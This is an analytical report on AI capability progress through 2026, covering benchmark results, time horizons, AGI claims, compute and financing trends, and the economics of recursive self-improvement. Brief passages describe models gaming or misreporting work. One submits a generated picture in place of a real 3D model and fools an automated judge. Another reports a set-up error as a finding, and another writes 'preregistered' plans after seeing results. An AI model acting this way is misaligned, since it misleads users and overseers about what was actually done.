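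Some of that rise comes from better test conditions. The early systems had a budget of $30 a project. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that kept criticising the work until it approved the result. These changes make the latest figures a fairer measure of what the models can do, but they also make the models appear to have improved faster than they did.

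In one failed project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5 produced the best AI version so far, but its prongs were too crude for any jeweller to accept. In another, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block. An automated judge missed many such faults and passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. This is also a problem for training, because reinforcement learning on such work would need a grader that detects when a model cheats.

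### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

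Most of METR's tasks involve software. When METR applied its method to other fields in 2025, it found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming and reasoning. Models have since become much better at this work. OpenAI says Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task.

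A time horizon assumes that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but this doesn't hold for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on its projects did not fall as the human time rose, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music or test a fast video game, which a professional does quickly. We therefore can't use a 16-hour horizon for software to predict which 16-hour jobs a model can do in other fields.

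### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It scored each model by the share of requirements its work met, using the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 per cent, but a human manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

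The two figures are compatible. If a task has ten requirements and a system has an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 1.3 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the same pattern in AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks based on thousands of emails, messages and other files. Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model but fully completed 3 per cent of the tasks.

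The models did best on clearly defined work such as data analysis. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing, when a competent researcher would have suspected a problem with the set-up.

The test also changes as AI improves. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Leaving out tasks that AI has mastered lowers the score, so the 65 per cent figure understates how much of the organisation's work AI can do.

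Hong noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the six models that fell short of the employee standard in Epoch AI's report of 17 November included the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A top score on a general scale evidently isn't enough to meet that standard in these jobs.

### Uneven gains in the newest models

Mollick chose the tasks for his trials of Fable 5.2, gave the instructions and judged the results himself, so the trials show what one expert user noticed but cannot provide a success rate. In One Useful Thing, he describes how the model turned a small USB keypad into a games console at the first attempt. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for doing this, so the model read the code of the keypad's apps to find out how to control the lights and the joystick, then wrote six games.

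The model also wrote an economics paper on what happened when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the design was clever and the work better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had asked it to register its plan in advance, but it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results. When he asked for a course on the poets and novelists W. H. Auden once taught, the first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game with bells. The model could fix such faults in minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

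Other reviewers rank the leading models differently depending on the type of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the same model has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants.

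A single upgrade can have uneven effects, as a comparison of two successive versions of Fable shows. The figures come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* and from Zvi.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (simulated robot control) | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% |
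| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 55.8% | 67.6% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 87.6% | 85.6% |

Under the ECI's formula, a single improvement in general capability could raise scores by different amounts, since benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope. It could not lower a score, although a two-point drop may be noise. The jump in robot control is so much larger than the others that Anthropic probably worked on it directly. The company says the model also improved on robot tasks without specific training. This suggests that skills carry over from some robot tasks to others, but the model may still have had a lot of training on robots. It would be more impressive if a model trained on no robot data had improved as much.

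### The claims of September 2026

Brockman and Huang both had an interest in saying that AGI had arrived when GPT-6 Astra came out, since Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips. Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed. The evidence was strong for mathematics and learning new games. It was weaker for ordinary work, where Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on many of the other proposed tests. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow came from a more capable internal model, so it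 is not evidence of what Astra can do.

Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. To pass, a system must complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. One spectacular result is therefore not enough, but a developer who knows the tasks can train a system for them.

The claim is strongest under the loosest published definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks even the early language models were general enough to qualify. Mollick judged that a newer model than Astra almost met his standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and models that can't do Epoch AI's office work acceptably are far from meeting it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Astra has shown this for one family of games.

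Two researchers who helped to establish the term AGI were unconvinced for other reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel had used Astra and found that it only did things he could do, but faster. Bach's objection concerns how a system learns, so no score on a work test could resolve it. Goertzel's standard is higher than most definitions of human-level AI, which a system would meet if it could do everything he can.

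### What each view predicted

People who expect general ability to come from scale predicted that a single model would improve at many unrelated tasks, and this has happened. Gwern's version of this view, in which varied training teaches a network how to learn, also fits the results on ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't explain why models that learn a strange game faster than most people still produce unusable charts. Those charts are closer to the training data than the games are, so one would expect models to learn to make charts first, even if the models need more scale, as supporters can argue.

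Sutskever's view that something is missing from how models generalise fits that contrast better, since he predicted excellent test scores alongside clumsy mistakes in practical work. LeCun's claim that today's agents can't predict the results of their actions fits the evidence less well, because on ARC-AGI-3 Astra built a working model of each game by acting and watching what happened. But the games have exact rules that fit easily into written notes, so he could still be right about physical settings such as kitchens and building sites.

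The view that machines gain skills one by one predicted the uneven profiles, the Claude component and the heavy spending on specialised data. It also implied that models would do badly at unfamiliar games, but they no longer do. Someone defending the view would have to argue that developers had trained the models on something similar, which is possible but becomes harder to believe with each new kind of puzzle that models solve within a year.

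According to Moravec's paradox, the skills that evolution refined longest, such as perception and movement, are the hardest to reproduce in machines. This now holds only partly. Robot control was among frontier models' weakest skills until one upgrade more than doubled the score, at least in simulation. Taste and noticing one's own mistakes now look as difficult for machines as hand-eye coordination, though evolution gives no obvious reason why they should be.

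The results on the freelance projects fit a mixture of these views. Models have succeeded at more of the projects as they improved, as one would expect if abilities are shared, but their success has little to do with how long the work takes a person. If developers have to train models for most of the remaining skills separately, broad progress will last only as long as they can afford the data and computing power for all of them.

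## How long computing power can keep growing, and what speed cannot hurry

Since 2020, the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips improve much more slowly. Most of the growth has come from higher spending, which can't keep rising this fast for another decade.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

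The computation in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together, these imply that training computation grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

Some of the extra money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI found that the time the largest models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Using the same chips for 40 per cent longer costs about 40 per cent more, so spending per month of training has grown 3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5-fold:

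2.5 (spending per month) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (more operations per dollar) ≈ 5.2

Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early with the chips and methods then available, or start later with better ones. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the combined improvement is 4.05-fold a year. The useful work done by a run that starts L years before the deadline is then proportional to L × 4.05^(−L). The best length is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months, and runs of six or twelve months achieve about 6 per cent less. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the best length around May 2027, give or take a couple of years. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

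Developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Across the industry, growth is slower. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

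A count of operations leaves out gains in memory and in the connections between chips. Those gains helped the capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### Ten more years at this rate

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's annual output. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. The table extends present growth rates and assumes that investment across the whole industry grows by 70 per cent a year, as it has at the big cloud companies.

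| Spender | Yearly spending, 2026 | Growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | Passes today's world output in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 billion | 4-fold | $41 trillion | $42,000 trillion | 6 years |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 3-fold | $12 trillion | $3,000 trillion | 7 years |
| All AI capital spending | $1 trillion | 1.7-fold | $14 trillion | $200 trillion | 9 years |

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the rest of the industry for a while because they started with a small share of the total. They probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth after that would require total investment to more than double every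 year, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because each year's money would buy better chips and most of the old ones would still work. But the compute a fixed budget buys grows 1.49-fold a year, or tenfold in 5.8 years, while training compute has been growing tenfold every 1.4 years. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so another round of scaling like the one since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

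### Power, chips, data and money

Developers would run short of something else long before their spending reached the size of the world economy, and electric power is the most visible candidate. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's power needs grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. If they kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States.

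The price of electricity is unlikely to limit the growth of computing power over the next few years. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so doubling the price of electricity would add little to the total. Builders can finish such a site in about two years. They have more trouble with permits, grid connections and local opposition, which helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

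**Chip production** requires making processors and then joining each one to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified packaging and memory, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks of 2025. By May 2026 memory made up 63 per cent of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52 per cent two years earlier.

Suppliers have responded quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. The gap can't widen for long, because prices rise until some customers give up. The price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30 per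 cent by May.

**Training data** doesn't have to grow as fast as compute, but a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would still need about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as many as Chinchilla used. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out at about the time growth in compute slows.

Developers can reuse text, have models write more of it, and build problems for reinforcement learning. AI systems may be able to build many of those problems themselves, which would make the supply of problems much easier to expand than the stock of human writing. But the post's author suspects that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities a model already gained from text. If so, more problems would not make up for a shortage of text. The newest models' success at unfamiliar games is some evidence against this, but nobody outside the companies knows how those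 models were trained.

**Capital** is the hardest limit to judge, because investors pay for computers now in the hope of revenue later. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at that pace.

So far, lenders have been willing to fund the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the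 protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which would be repaid last, pays 8.5 per cent. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for data centres, with partial guarantees from Google.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, especially since revenue has kept up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. But guarantees from suppliers concentrate the risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose orders while having to cover its customer's debts. The lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone could cost nearly $700 billion.

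### A forecast from 2024, halfway through

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether electric power, chip production, data and the delays inside large computers would allow training compute to keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times as much compute as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

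The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. With each chip running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, the whole site could perform this much in nine months, or 2.4 × 10^7 seconds:

1.5 × 10^6 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 2.4 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP

That is about a fourteenth of the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site could do the full run by early 2029. Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would be somewhat behind that pace. Developers can also train across several sites at once.

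So the forecast looks sound on hardware, but it is less certain that companies will use the hardware for such large training runs. OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, and GPT-5's run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Companies have published little about their recent runs, so the evidence for fivefold growth in training compute comes mostly from before 2025. A company could get a much larger run from the same chips by raising the 10 per cent share, but it could do this only once, and it would have fewer chips left for experiments.

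### Steps that have to wait for each other

The delays Epoch AI considered arise because a computer must train on batches of text in sequence, adjusting the model's parameters after each batch before starting the next. Dividing a batch among more chips gives each one less to calculate, but they still have to exchange results, and signals take time to travel. In *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), Epoch AI expected this to hinder runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly more than Colossus 2 could do in nine months, and put the absolute "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Bigger batches might raise both limits by giving each chip more to do between exchanges.

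A trained model also has to work in sequence when it answers. A large language model comes nowhere near thinking millions of times faster than a person, even though transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most some hundreds of times. At 100 tokens a second, a chip running at two billion cycles a second uses 20 million cycles for each token, because the token has to pass through all the network's layers in turn and the chip has to fetch each layer's parameters from memory. At that rate, a network with 100 layers completes 10,000 steps a second, each depending on the one before. That is perhaps a hundred times faster than a chain of neurons, and each step does less than some neuroscientists think a neuron does.

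Customers can buy some of this speed. According to Zvi, Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for double the price, $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a job takes two million output tokens and the normal speed is 100 tokens a second. The fast mode finishes in 2.2 hours instead of 5.6 and costs $80 more, so each hour saved costs $24. That is worth paying if an engineer is waiting for the result, but not if the job runs overnight.

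The model is the same in both cases, so it contains no more knowledge and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Speed adds an ability only when time was the obstacle. A chess program on a faster computer can look further ahead in the time allowed, and a robot that reacts sooner can catch a falling cup. Researchers with fast machines can try methods that once took too long to test, as Moravec argued in 1976. But Marcus's small network, which could not copy odd numbers, would still make the same mistake on a faster computer.

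One of Fable 5.2's results lies between these cases. A team of 1,000 agents rewrote the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a language that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. One agent working at the same rate would have needed almost three and a half years. Mathematicians already had the proof, so the agents did not have to discover whether the theorem was true. The work suited a large team because a long proof breaks into many smaller ones, and software can check each of them at once.

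### Amdahl's law

Most projects include some work that a faster computer does not shorten. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that this part limits the gain for the whole:

overall gain = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k)

Here w is the share of the original time that stays the same, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a 100-day project includes 20 days of waiting for experiments or people's decisions. If an AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast AI, it would still take 20 days, so the project can never become more than five times faster.

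| Speed-up of the rest | 5% of the time is waiting | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The law assumes that the project stays the same, and people who expect very rapid progress can fairly object that it may change. A researcher with unlimited time to think between experiments might choose better ones and need half as many, which would cut the 20 days to ten and double the maximum gain. Some tests can move into simulation. Once waiting takes up most of the project, people also have more reason to pay for extra laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts strong incentives of this kind, but it still expects physical research to have advanced less than digital work by 2030. Better design by a machine would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years.

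### Whether AI research could replace more chips

AI research is mostly digital, so it is where fast machines are most likely to speed up their own improvement. If AI systems could find better algorithms quickly enough, effective compute might keep growing after spending on chips levelled off. Davidson's model included this feedback loop, but in 2023 he had little evidence of how strong it would be.

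Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. In the company's comparison of decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. These figures measure how much researchers use AI and how useful they think it is, not how many more discoveries it has led to.

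Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, mostly economists, tried to work out how strong the loop would have to be. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

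- **The return to research** is how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- **The response of capability to algorithms** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or 15 points for a tenfold gain.
- **The response of research to capability** is how much more research gets done when the available AI is one point better. They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated what it would have to be: 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

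If each extra point raises productivity by 15 per cent, an AI that is one point better increases research effort enough to make the next AI about one further point better, and so on without end. They estimated the real figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about two and a half points including the first.

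Even 9 per cent is probably too high. The people surveyed may have overestimated the benefit, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which come to between 2 and 4 per cent a point. Engineers' work is also only part of research, which includes waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, so by Amdahl's law, making the engineers four times faster makes the research less than four times faster.

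The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent. A true response of 9 per cent would then be enough. If research effort now grows fivefold a year, because companies have put so much compute into coding agents, and efficiency still only triples, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but they think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule it out for the near future.

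Diminishing returns could weaken the loop again. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers, because people find the easy improvements first. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. And AI may improve only some parts of the job. If training requires two processes that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the total compute falls only to 50.5 per cent of its original level. Progress would speed up briefly and then stall until AI also learned to improve the other process.

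The loop might not remove the need for more chips even if it were strong enough to sustain itself. Many of the best algorithms help most in large training runs, so a developer with fixed hardware could have many good ideas that it could neither test nor use. Better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips, and this second loop is already running at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is slower than the software loop because it depends on electricity, factories and lenders.

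Faster AI research could also improve only some of AI's abilities. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making an algorithm more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers it plausible that AI systems will rapidly get better at mathematics and optimising code while taste, vision and learning on the job improve slowly. In that case, faster research would not soon produce a system that matches people across nearly all tasks, unless that research found a better way for AI to learn.
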